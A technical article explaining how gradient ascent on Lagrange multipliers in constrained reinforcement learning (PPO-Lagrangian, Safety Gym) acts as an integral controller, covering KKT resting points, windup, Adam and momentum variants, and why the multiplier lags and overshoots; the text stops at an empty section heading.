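# Gradient ascent on Lagrange multipliers as integral feedback control in constrained reinforcement learning

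## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of the multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise reward while keeping a second quantity, its cost, under a fixed limit. Researchers apply it to robots that must avoid collisions and to machines that run on a power budget. Many methods enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number that sets how heavily training penalises each unit of cost, and adjust it during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual adjustment rule is an integral controller, a mechanism that also helps a car's cruise control hold its speed.

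### The constrained problem

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Theorists usually discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

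Cost accumulates in the same way, from a separate signal. Stooke and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. A robot has 1,000 steps to reach as many goal positions as it can. Hazards are scattered over the arena, often on the direct path to the goal, and touching one adds cost without necessarily slowing the robot down. A robot that ignores the hazards therefore collects more reward but also more cost.

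The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the formal statement of this conflict. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function, a cost function and a cost limit $d$. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J(\pi)$ for its expected cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \le d.$$

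The constraint limits only the expected cost, so it gives no guarantee about any particular episode or moment within one. A policy that has zero cost in half of its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25. Practice also differs slightly from the theory in that cost is not discounted. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, counts a policy as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25.

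### The multiplier as a price

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single objective and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian moves the condition into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The term $J - d$ is the violation, positive when the policy is over the safety limit and negative when it is under. Suppose we choose a policy first and then the λ that minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy is over the limit, increasing λ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without bound. If it is under the limit, $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy that maximizes this minimum therefore solves the constrained problem. Algorithms instead set λ first and let the policy respond. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that both orders give the same optimal value for constrained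 reinforcement learning.

For a given λ, the product $\lambda d$ is constant, so the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ is the one that maximises $J_R - \lambda J$. The multiplier therefore acts as a price on cost, measured in reward. At λ = 2, an extra unit of cost raises the objective only if it brings in more than two units of reward. The limit $d$ affects the policy only through the value of λ.

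If the price is too low, the policy buys more cost than the limit allows. If it is too high, the result is an over-conservative policy, one whose cost sits well under the limit and which gives up reward for it. Between them lies the optimal multiplier λ\*, at which the best response to the price just meets the limit. (Where the unconstrained optimum is already safe, λ\* is zero.)

A value of λ\* found once and kept fixed may not work across tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight simulated tasks at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each, for a total of 2,000 training runs. Cost fell as λ rose, as expected if λ acts as a price on cost. But the λ at which cost crossed a given limit differed from task to task, even though they rescaled the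 cost gradient so that λ = 1 always gave reward and cost equal weight.

When Spoor and colleagues trained with a fixed multiplier λ\* picked from such a sweep, the average cost could still end up above the limit or well below it. On a walking task with a limit of 25, λ\* produced an average cost of about 3 and a return of about 2,670, while a multiplier adjusted automatically during training reached a cost of about 23 and a return of about 3,130. On a task in which the robot pushes an object, with the same limit, the fixed value gave a cost of about 28. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the smoothing they applied to the sweep, and results varied widely between seeds, so no single figure deserves much weight. The amount of computation the sweep requires is less open to doubt, and it is the practical reason for adjusting the multiplier during training.

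*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason in an applied setting. A common way to save energy is to subtract a hand-chosen, fixed multiple of the size of the vehicle's actions from its reward. The constrained version instead takes a budget for measured power, and training adjusts λ to the value that budget requires for the vehicle and task.

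### One training iteration

The most common algorithm of this type is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each batch of data can move the policy. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced PPO-Lagrangian together with Safety Gym in 2019. *CRAX* includes it among its baselines, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) calls it a standard approach in the field.

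In each iteration, the program first runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost. Spoor and colleagues used 20,000 steps per iteration, or 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. The program then estimates $J$ by averaging the total cost of the completed episodes.

The multiplier comes next. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to λ is $-(J-d)$, and since λ is supposed to make $\mathcal{L}$ small, the step goes against that derivative, which means up when the violation is positive:

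$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J - d)\bigr).$$

This is the dual update, or gradient ascent on the multiplier. $K$ is the step size, and the max keeps the multiplier nonnegative, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing harm.

The policy update needs to know which actions in the batch were good, and two further neural networks supply that. The reward critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards, and the cost critic does the same for cost. Comparing what happened after an action with the critic's estimate yields an advantage, a measure of how much more reward (or cost) the action led to than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian merges the two advantages into one:

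$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose an action brought 2 more units of reward than usual and 1 more unit of cost. At λ = 0.5 its combined advantage is 1.0, so the update makes the action more likely. At λ = 3 its combined advantage is −0.25, so the update makes it less likely. The extra reward exactly offsets the extra cost at λ = 2.

Stooke and colleagues introduced the division by 1 + λ because a large λ would otherwise produce very large, destabilising changes to the policy. It gives reward and cost weights of 1/(1+λ) and λ/(1+λ), which sum to one, and does not change which actions are preferred. Some recent papers, including *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, omit the division. Stooke and colleagues also explain why they use two critics instead of one. Earlier methods trained a single critic on reward and penalty combined, which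 goes out of date whenever λ changes.

In OmniSafe (2023), a widely used open-source library of these algorithms, the program now goes through the batch in small random portions, adjusting the reward critic, then the cost critic, then the policy on each one. The critics learn by reducing the squared difference between their predictions and targets computed from the recorded rewards and costs. The settings of Spoor and colleagues allow up to 400 small steps per iteration, but the program stops early if the policy has drifted too far from the one that collected the data. The program then discards the batch, and the new policy collects another.

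Here the cost critic influences only the policy, while the multiplier responds to the measured cost of whole episodes.

Sources differ on whether to update the multiplier λ before or after the policy. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code updates λ first, but the library's written guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, updates it last. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which turns logical rules into several costs with a multiplier for each, also updates the multipliers after the policy. If λ is updated first, its new value applies to the batch that prompted the change; otherwise, it takes effect on the next batch.

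### A single update in numbers

The documentation of SafePO, another open-source library, contains a small example that shows the sizes involved. In SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* the cost limit is 25, the multiplier starts at 0.001, its step size is 0.035 and the measured cost per episode is 50. The violation is 50 − 25 = 25, so the plain dual update gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow 0.001 + 0.035 \times 25 = 0.876,$$

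a rise of 0.875. Before the step, cost carried about 0.1% of the weight in the combined advantage. After it, cost carries about 47%.

If the next batch had a cost of 10, the violation would be −15 and λ would fall by 0.525, to 0.351. A second batch at 10 would lower λ to −0.174, and the max operation would set it to zero.

SafePO's code would produce different numbers, because it passes the violation through Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. Adam's first step is about equal to the step size whatever the gradient, so λ would rise from 0.001 to roughly 0.036, a twenty-fifth of the increase under the plain rule. The multiplier in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also takes one Adam step per iteration. Papers and documentation still tend to print the plain rule, as OmniSafe's guide does. Of the two, only the plain rule matches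 integral control exactly.

### The vocabulary of feedback loops

Control engineering studies systems that measure their own output and use the measurement to correct it. Cruise control is closer to the present case than an ordinary household thermostat because it can open the throttle by different amounts, while the thermostat only switches the furnace on and off. Caltech's *Cruise control* describes a loop that senses the speed, compares it with the desired speed, and speeds up or slows down the car accordingly.

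The desired speed is the setpoint, the speedometer reading is the measurement, and the difference between them is the error. The controller turns the error into a throttle position. The throttle acts on the engine and the car, which together form the controlled system, or what engineers call the "plant". Each part has a counterpart in constrained reinforcement learning.

| Part of the loop | Cruise control | Constrained reinforcement learning |
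|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | chosen speed | cost limit $d$ |
| Measurement | speedometer reading | average cost per episode |
| Error | chosen speed minus actual speed | violation $J - d$ |
| Controller | throttle rule | dual update |
| Control signal | throttle position | multiplier λ |
| Controlled system | engine and car | everything between a change in λ and the resulting change in measured cost |

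The error has the opposite sign in the last column because more throttle raises speed, whereas a higher λ lowers cost, so the controller has to increase λ when cost is above its limit. The agent's learning acts somewhat like a hill. Stooke and colleagues note that as the agent gets better at earning reward, the upward pressure on its cost changes, and the multiplier has to respond.

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, compares controlling a car's speed with and without feedback. In its simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade subtracts 5 mph. If the controller fixes the throttle in advance for 65 mph, without measuring the speed, the car slows to 60 mph on that hill. Engineers call this open-loop control, and a fixed λ is also open-loop because somebody chose it beforehand and it doesn't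 change with the measured cost. If the controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the speed error, the car holds about 64.3 mph on the hill.

Even on level ground, though, it settles near 64.4 instead of 65, because this rule produces no throttle without some error. The rule is an example of proportional action, in which the control signal is proportional to the present error. Integral action makes the signal proportional to the accumulated sum of past errors. An integral controller keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow, and it can then hold a steady throttle at zero error because the sum remains. Åström and Murray (2020) show in *Feedback Systems* that if a loop with integral action settles, it settles with no error. The dual update is a form of integral action, since each violation it adds to λ stays there until later violations of the opposite sign cancel it.

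A trained policy is itself a kind of feedback controller that maps the state to an action at every step of an episode. The multiplier λ belongs to a slower loop around the policy. It stays constant while the agent plays and changes once per training iteration, so Stooke and colleagues index their equations by iteration instead of time step. In the runs of Spoor and colleagues, which lasted 35 million steps at 20,000 per iteration, λ changed only 1,750 times. A delay of ten updates in that loop is 200,000 steps of experience.

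## Why the multiplier update is an integral controller

The dual update accumulates constraint violations the same way the integral term in a cruise control accumulates speed errors. Writing out several updates in a row shows that the match is exact.

### Unrolling the update

Leave out the max operation for now. Two updates from a starting value $\lambda_0$ give $\lambda_2 = \lambda_0 + K(J_0 - d) + K(J_1 - d)$, and $k$ updates give

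$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + K\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(J_i - d),$$

where $J_i$ is the cost measured in iteration $i$.

Suppose $K = 0.01$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, the limit is 25, and five successive batches have costs of 75, 55, 35, 25 and 25. The violations are 50, 30, 10, 0 and 0, so λ goes to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Once the cost reaches the limit, λ stays at 0.9 because every past violation counts equally in the sum, however old it is. To bring λ back to zero, the policy would have to build up 90 units of negative violation, for example by running at a cost of 16 for ten updates.

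If the cost changes little between updates, the sum is close to an integral. With time $t$ counted in updates,

$$\lambda(t) \approx \lambda(0) + K\int_0^t \bigl(J(s) - d\bigr)\,ds, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K\,(J - d).$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, go through the same steps and call the classical update a pure integral controller, meaning that λ has no term proportional to the current violation or its rate of change.

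The derivation works because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so λ does not appear in its own increment. All gradient methods accumulate gradients in some sense, and Stooke and colleagues cite Hu and Lessard, who interpret ordinary gradient descent as integral control of the gradient. This interpretation is more literal for the multiplier, because the gradient with respect to λ is already the difference between a measurement and a setpoint.

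### The rest of the loop

Stooke and colleagues write the whole of constrained training as a dynamical system:

$$\theta_{k+1} = F(\theta_k, \lambda_k), \qquad J_k = J(\pi_{\theta_k}), \qquad \lambda_k = h(J_0, \dots, J_k, d).$$

θ is the vector of the policy network's weights, and $F$ is everything one training iteration does to θ, including the advantage estimates, the random minibatches and the early stopping. Nobody has a formula for $F$. The rule $h$ turns the history of measured costs into a multiplier, and the dual update is one possible $h$. So $F$ and the cost measurement are the controlled system, and $h$ is the controller. In this version the multiplier is updated before the policy, so its sum includes the current batch. If the policy is updated first, the sum ends one iteration earlier.

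For the simplest policy update, a plain gradient step of size η, they can write $F$ out:

$$F(\theta, \lambda) = \theta + \eta\nabla J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\eta\nabla J(\theta).$$

The term $\eta\nabla J_R$ moves the policy towards more reward regardless of λ, and in a task with hazards on the way to the goal, this usually raises cost. The last term lowers cost with a strength proportional to λ. The controller has to bring λ to the value at which the two terms' effects on cost cancel. PPO does not take plain gradient steps, so the formula is only a guide to how PPO-Lagrangian behaves.

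Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, treat the policy update as a black box and assume only that a higher multiplier leads to a lower violation. If a higher multiplier instead led to a higher violation, a violation would raise λ, which would raise the violation further. The sweeps by Spoor and colleagues support the assumption on eight tasks, where cost fell as the fixed λ rose. But they measured cost at the end of training, and a single noisy policy update can still move cost in the wrong direction.

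### Where the multiplier can rest

Now put the max operation back. The multiplier stays where it is only if

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + K(J - d)\bigr).$$

If λ is positive, this requires $J = d$. If λ is zero, it requires only $J \le d$. Any other combination moves λ. Both cases fit in one line:

$$J \le d, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(J - d) = 0.$$

These conditions are among the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy. They require that the policy respect the limit, that the multiplier λ not be negative, and that λ be positive only if the policy's cost is at the limit. The remaining KKT condition is $\nabla J_R = \lambda\nabla J$, which means that no small change to the policy gains reward at a better rate than λ per unit of cost. The gradient form of $F$ leaves θ unchanged exactly when this condition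 holds. The loop can therefore rest only at points that satisfy all the KKT conditions.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in a different way in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*. They define a residual, $\max(0, \lambda + \rho(J-d)) - \lambda$, where ρ is a scale, and show that it is zero exactly when the constraint holds and, if the constraint is slack, λ is zero. When ρ = $K$, the residual is the change in λ from one dual update.

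The resting conditions include neither the step size $K$ nor any property of $F$. Multiplying all rewards by ten also makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger, as Stooke and colleagues point out, but the integral rule still has to bring cost to the limit before it can stop, and it needs no model of the task to do so.

The result is weaker than it may sound, for two reasons. The KKT conditions hold at local optima as well as global ones, and a neural-network policy can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Also, a loop that can rest only at the right place may never come to rest. Even then the sum gives some protection. The max operation only ever raises λ, so after $N$ updates

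$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(J_i - d) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{K N}.$$

Suppose λ starts at 0 and ends at 2 after 1,750 updates with $K = 0.01$. The average violation over the run is then at most about 0.11 units of cost, whether or not the cost ever settled. But this average covers all the policies during training. Half of them could have been 20 units over the limit and half 20 units under, and the final policy could be in either half.

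### What other pricing rules leave behind

A rough model makes the comparison with simpler rules concrete. Suppose that the policy's eventual cost falls in a straight line as λ rises,

$$J = J_{\text{free}} - S\lambda,$$

where $J_{\text{free}}$ is the cost at λ = 0 and $S$ is the cost sensitivity. Let the limit be 25 and let $S = 10$. At first $J_{\text{free}} = 60$, so the price that just meets the limit is 3.5. Later the agent becomes better at earning reward and $J_{\text{free}}$ rises to 70.

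| Rule | λ, then cost, at $J_{\text{free}} = 60$ | λ, then cost, at $J_{\text{free}} = 70$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 3 | 3.0, cost 30 | 3.0, cost 40 |
| Proportional, λ = 0.4 × violation | 2.8, cost 32 | 3.6, cost 34 |
| Integral, once it has settled | 3.5, cost 25 | 4.5, cost 25 |

With a fixed multiplier, the cost misses the limit by an amount that depends on the error in the guess, and the miss grows by the full 10 units when the task changes. The proportional rule does better but cannot hold the cost at the limit, because zero violation would make the multiplier zero and the cost would go back up to 60. It settles instead at a violation of $(J_{\text{free}} - d)/(1 + S K_P)$, where $K_P$ is its gain, just as Pearson's car settled near 64.4 mph instead of 65. A tenfold higher $K_P$ would shrink the first violation from 7 to about 0.85, but then an error of 5 in the measured cost would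 shift the multiplier by 20.

The quadratic penalty, an older alternative to multipliers, is a proportional rule. It subtracts $\tfrac{c}{2}(J-d)^2$ from the objective when the policy is over the limit, so its gradient has the same effect on the policy as a multiplier of $c\,(J-d)$. Combining it with a learned multiplier gives the augmented Lagrangian, whose effective multiplier is $\lambda + c\,(J-d)$. Liu and colleagues describe the two parts as an integral component and a proportional correction. Stooke and colleagues, who added proportional and derivative terms, kept the integral term because only that term removes a steady violation.

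Real training runs match the model well. With a cost limit of 25, the runs in which Spoor and colleagues adjusted λ by gradient ascent ended at average costs between 19.9 and 27.8 on the eight tasks, about 2 units from the limit on average. Runs with a second automatic rule, which also had a proportional term, ended between 16.8 and 30.8, about 4 units away. Runs with fixed multipliers ended between 0.5 and 28.1, about 15 units away, though some of that gap comes from how they picked the fixed values. The standard deviation across seeds for gradient ascent ranged from 0.6 to 15, so some runs exceeded the limit even when the average cost was close to it.

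### The floor at zero and the division by 1 + λ

Textbook integral control is linear: doubling the error doubles the response. Two parts of PPO-Lagrangian break this.

The max operation keeps λ from falling below zero, so λ equals $K$ times the sum of violations since it was last zero. This matters early in training. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an untrained robot hardly moves, so its cost is 0 for the first 40 updates. Without the floor at zero, the sum would reach −1,000 and λ, at $K = 0.01$, would reach −10. When the robot then learned to move and began to exceed the limit by 25, λ would need another 40 updates to get back to zero. Control engineers call this windup. The floor prevents it if the program clips the stored sum itself, not just the λ it passes to the policy. Stooke and colleagues clip both in their PID version.

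Liu and colleagues describe the floor as a saturation with a dead zone. If the cost fluctuates between 10 and 20 under a limit of 25, λ stays at zero and the noise doesn't affect the policy. But with $K = 0.01$ and a cost that alternates between 19 and 29, λ alternates between 0 and 0.04, because the floor cuts off part of each downward step. The agent is then penalized slightly even though its average cost of 24 is within the limit.

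Some implementations also cap λ. OmniSafe has an optional upper bound, and *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* capped the multiplier at 2.0 for two other constrained algorithms, FOCOPS and CUP. With a cap, λ can also settle at the upper bound. In the rough model above, where λ needs to reach 3.5 to satisfy the constraint, a cap of 2 would leave the cost at 40 permanently.

The other nonlinearity is the division by 1 + λ, which gives cost a weight of $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ in the policy update. Raising λ from 0 to 1 raises $u$ from 0 to 50%, but raising λ from 9 to 10 raises $u$ only from 90% to 90.9%. A step of the same size therefore changes the mix of gradients much less when λ is already high. Likewise, when λ falls from 10 to 5, cost still keeps 83% of the weight. The division changes the path to the resting point but not its location. Stooke and colleagues mention that a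 controller could set $u$ directly, between 0 and 1, but they did not test it.

### Variants that are not pure integrators

The optimiser that updates λ determines which controller a program runs. OmniSafe's source code defines a loss of $-\lambda(J-d)$, passes it to the PyTorch optimiser named in the configuration file, and then clips λ at zero. The result is exactly the dual update if that optimiser is SGD, which takes plain gradient steps, but not if it is Adam, which SafePO uses.

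In practice, implementations often update the multiplier with Adam. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, lists Adam with a step size of 0.035 for several Lagrangian methods and SGD with a step size of 0.78 for another, but these step sizes are not directly comparable. FSRL, another open-source library, is closer to the textbook update. It sets the multiplier with a PID controller that reduces to the SGD update when the proportional and derivative gains are zero.

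The training logs in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* show how far Adam departs from the plain rule. Two driving runs began with violations of 45.45 and 150.40. With a step size of 0.035, the plain rule would have raised λ by about 1.6 in the first run and 5.3 in the second, but Adam raised it by 0.035 in both.

Besides rescaling the gradient, Adam averages recent gradients, which is a form of momentum. Sohrabi and colleagues worked out what momentum does to a multiplier. With momentum, each update adds to λ a quantity φ that carries over from one update to the next:

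$$\varphi \leftarrow \beta\varphi + \alpha\,(J-d), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \varphi.$$

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, a single violation of 10 followed by none raises λ by 0.1, then by 0.09, then by 0.081, and so on towards a total of 1.0. λ passes half of that total on the seventh update. An integral controller with a gain of 0.1 would have added the whole 1.0 at once. The momentum rule is therefore that integral controller minus the part that has not yet been added, which is a weighted sum of recent violations.

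Their Theorem 1 states this in general. Momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to an integral gain and a proportional gain of

$$K_I = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad K_P = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

with the proportional term acting on a moving average of the violation. In the example these are 0.1 and −0.9. An ordinary proportional term raises the price while the violation is high and releases it as the violation shrinks. A negative one holds the price down while the violation is high and adds to it as the violation shrinks. The common variant called Nesterov momentum never gives a positive $K_P$ either. Only the standard form with a negative β, which reverses part of the previous step, does.

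Sohrabi and colleagues suggest that this may be why momentum fails to stabilize Lagrangian training, but their experiments give stronger evidence for the failure than for the explanation. On a small classification problem with one multiplier per training example, plain gradient ascent, positive and negative momentum, and Adam all failed to reach the optimal multipliers over a wide range of step sizes. When they trained an image classifier to keep 30% of the connections in each layer, plain ascent left layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the target, and momentum with β = 0.3 left them between 2 and 26 points below. Mild positive momentum therefore did not solve the problem, but it was not clearly worse than no momentum.

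OmniSafe passes only the step size to Adam, so β stays at PyTorch's default of 0.9. If the typical violation is treated as constant at 25, the formulas give an integral gain of 0.035/25 = 0.0014 and a proportional gain of −0.0126. With a typical violation of 5, both are five times larger. The gains therefore depend on the size of past violations as well as the step size. With Adam, λ can still come to rest only once the violation is zero and the momentum has died away, but the bound on the average violation no longer holds exactly.

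Changing how the program stores λ also changes the controller. Some programs train an unrestricted number ω and compute λ from it, which makes the floor unnecessary. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is one case: its settings pass the multiplier through the softplus function, $\lambda = \ln(1 + e^{\omega})$. Gradient ascent on ω then gives, in continuous time,

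$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K\,(1 - e^{-\lambda})^2\,(J-d).$$

At λ = 3 the factor multiplying the violation is about 0.9, so the rule is nearly the ordinary integrator. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 0.009, so λ rises very slowly. The exponential form $\lambda = e^{\omega}$ gives $K\lambda^2(J-d)$, which is also slow near zero but speeds up without limit as λ grows. The same settings reduce the multiplier's learning rate linearly to zero by the end of training, which turns the integrator off and leaves any remaining violation uncorrected.

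The problem is harder when safety must hold in every state and not just on average, because each state then needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study neural networks that take a state and output its multiplier. Gradient ascent on the network's weights does not perform the dual update state by state. A violation in one state changes weights that all states share, so the multiplier also changes in nearby safe states, and later updates can erase the value that a dangerous state still needs. The researchers instead compute the value that a true dual update would give for each sampled state and train the network to reproduce it, which is meant to restore a separate integrator for every state.

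Finally, the integrator can be leaky. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), λ grows in proportion to the average violation of a batch and shrinks by a fixed fraction if the batch has none, so a positive λ is always changing. If a task needs a positive λ, λ decays until violations return and push it up again, so some violation is part of normal operation. The leak is needed because the violation signal in this method is never negative and could not lower λ by itself.

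### How the idea developed

The update is decades older than its description as a controller. Sohrabi and colleagues trace the method of descending on the decision while ascending on the multipliers to a 1958 work by Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa. In economic terms, the multiplier acts as the price of a scarce resource, rising while demand exceeds supply and falling when there is some to spare.

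John Platt and Alan Barr brought the scheme to neural networks in 1987, as a pair of differential equations. Stooke and colleagues report that Platt and Barr proved it converges under a condition on the problem's curvature, and noted that it tends to oscillate as it converges. In 1998, Song and Leland explicitly applied control theory to constrained neural networks, but derived only proportional rules, which by the argument above leave a steady violation.

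Internet engineers independently arrived at the same structure. In a scheme that Steven Low and David Lapsley published in 1999, each link raises a price in proportion to the traffic above its capacity and lowers it when traffic falls short, and senders slow down as prices rise. Capacity corresponds to the cost limit. A router's queue physically accumulates the difference between arriving and departing traffic, and its length cannot fall below zero. Liu and colleagues list later work by Feijer and Paganini in 2010 and by Cherukuri and colleagues in 2016 that analyzes such price dynamics as feedback systems.

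Stooke and colleagues brought the control view to constrained reinforcement learning in 2020. They wrote that even recent textbooks updated the multiplier using only the constraint's value, not its rate of change. They believed theirs was the first proportional-integral rule for a learned multiplier. The 2024 momentum theorem showed that several familiar optimisers belong to the same family.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 draw more on control theory. Cerone and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, analyse the multiplier dynamics in continuous time, including the non-smooth floor at zero. Liu and colleagues separate the multiplier applied to the policy from the stored one, so that noise in a single batch does not go straight into the stored value. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on disturbance rejection, model the policy's cost as a system with inertia, in which λ changes the cost's acceleration,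 not its level. Their printed equation adds λ to that acceleration, although a higher λ should push cost down. The multiplier rule they derive has the sensible sign and raises λ when cost is too high. They attribute the oscillations of existing methods to an integral controller that lags behind a changing policy.

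## Why the multiplier lags the cost and overshoots

The dual update raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling. λ therefore peaks after the cost does, when the cost has fallen back to the limit and violations stop adding to λ. At that point the policy meets the limit exactly, but the penalty on cost is at its highest so far and keeps pushing the cost below the limit.

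Suppose eight successive batches have costs of 25, 35, 39, 35, 25, 15, 11 and 15, with a limit of 25, $K = 0.01$ and λ starting at 1. After each batch, λ is 1.00, 1.10, 1.24, 1.34, 1.34, 1.24, 1.10 and 1.00. Cost is highest in the third batch, but λ is highest after the fourth and fifth. When cost is 35, λ is 1.10 if cost is rising and 1.34 if it is falling, so the same cost is penalized more heavily while the policy is improving than while it is getting worse.

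### A quarter of a cycle behind

For a smooth oscillation the lag has an exact size. Let the violation be $A\sin(\omega t)$, where $A$ is the height of the swing and ω its frequency in radians per update. Integrating $d\lambda/dt = K(J-d)$ gives

$$\lambda(t) = \bar\lambda + \frac{KA}{\omega}\,\sin(\omega t - 90^\circ),$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average multiplier. The 90 degrees do not depend on ω, so an integrator delays fast and slow oscillations by the same quarter of a cycle. Engineers call this a phase lag. University of Illinois' *Bode Plots*, a set of lecture slides for a control course, derives the same result, including the factor 1/ω that makes an integrator respond more strongly to slow oscillations.

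The lag in updates grows with the length of the cycle. If the cost takes 100 updates to complete a cycle, λ trails it by 25 updates. If it takes 400, λ trails by 100. With violations swinging 20 units either side of zero and $K = 0.001$, λ swings about 0.32 either side of its average in the 100-update cycle and about 1.27 in the 400-update cycle. A larger $K$ makes these swings larger but doesn't make them happen any earlier relative to the cost.

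Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. With the plain dual update, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase, which they describe as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller. In most of the suite's environments, they saw either oscillation or overshoot that was slow to settle.

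### Platt and Barr's oscillator

Overshoot requires a delay in the policy's response as well as the lag in λ. Suppose the policy moved at once to the cost that the current λ implies, along the straight line of the previous section, $J = J_0 - S\lambda$ (with $J_0$ now standing for the cost at λ = 0). The violation would then shrink at a rate proportional to its size, λ would rise ever more slowly, and both would settle without passing their targets. When the policy takes time to respond, the cost still reflects the smaller λ of earlier updates, so λ keeps rising after it has reached the right value.

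Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, combined the two delays in one equation. They were minimising a function under an equality constraint, but the argument carries over to constrained reinforcement learning as long as λ stays above zero. In continuous time, with a policy step size η, the policy's weights θ and the multiplier follow

$$\theta' = \eta\,(\nabla J_R - \lambda\nabla J), \qquad \lambda' = K\,(J-d),$$

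where a prime means the rate of change per update. Differentiating the first equation and putting the second into it removes λ' and leaves

$$\theta'' + \eta A\,\theta' + \eta K\,(J-d)\,\nabla J = 0, \qquad A = -\nabla^2 J_R + \lambda\,\nabla^2 J.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The first term is the mass's inertia. The middle term is friction, or damping, and its strength depends on $A$, the negative Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the Lagrangian. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the policy back towards the limit and grows with the violation. $K$ appears in the spring term but not the damping term, so a larger multiplier step size stiffens the spring without adding damping.

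Platt and Barr proved convergence with an energy argument. Add the energy of motion to the energy stored in the spring:

$$E = \tfrac12\,|\theta'|^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta K\,(J-d)^2, \qquad E' = -\eta\,\theta'^{\top} A\,\theta'.$$

If $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $\theta'^{\top}A\,\theta'$ is positive for every direction of movement, the energy falls whenever the weights are moving. If the weights and the multiplier also stay bounded, the system must come to rest, which it can do only where the constraint holds.

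They also described the effect of multiplying the constraint function by a strength $k$, which is equivalent to multiplying $K$ by $k^2$. As $k$ grows, the state begins damped oscillations around the constraint. As $k$ grows further, the oscillations become faster and the system takes longer to converge.

Whether $A$ is positive definite depends on the problem. It always is when the objective is a strictly convex quadratic and the constraint is piecewise linear. Platt and Barr's method found short tours through up to 240 cities in a travelling-salesman problem of this kind. Their other example was to turn a noisy grid of signals into a grid of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 in each row and column. There the objective is linear, so it has no curvature to provide damping, and the basic method's oscillations did not die down. Adding a quadratic penalty provided the damping, and a penalty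 strength of 0.2 was enough on both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 grid.

Neural-network policies come with no guarantee either. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) points out that when a problem is not convex, the Hessian can fail to be positive definite even at a correct solution. For example, consider a policy with a single weight θ, reward $\theta^2$ and cost θ, with θ at least 0 and a cost limit of 1. The best safe policy is θ = 1, where the KKT condition gives a multiplier of 2. With that multiplier, the Lagrangian is $\theta^2 - 2(\theta - 1)$, which is lowest at θ = 1, so the agent gains by moving in either direction. $A$ is −2 there, so the friction is negative and any small swing grows. The same can happen in a task where each extra unit of risk earns more reward than the last.

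### A model with two equations

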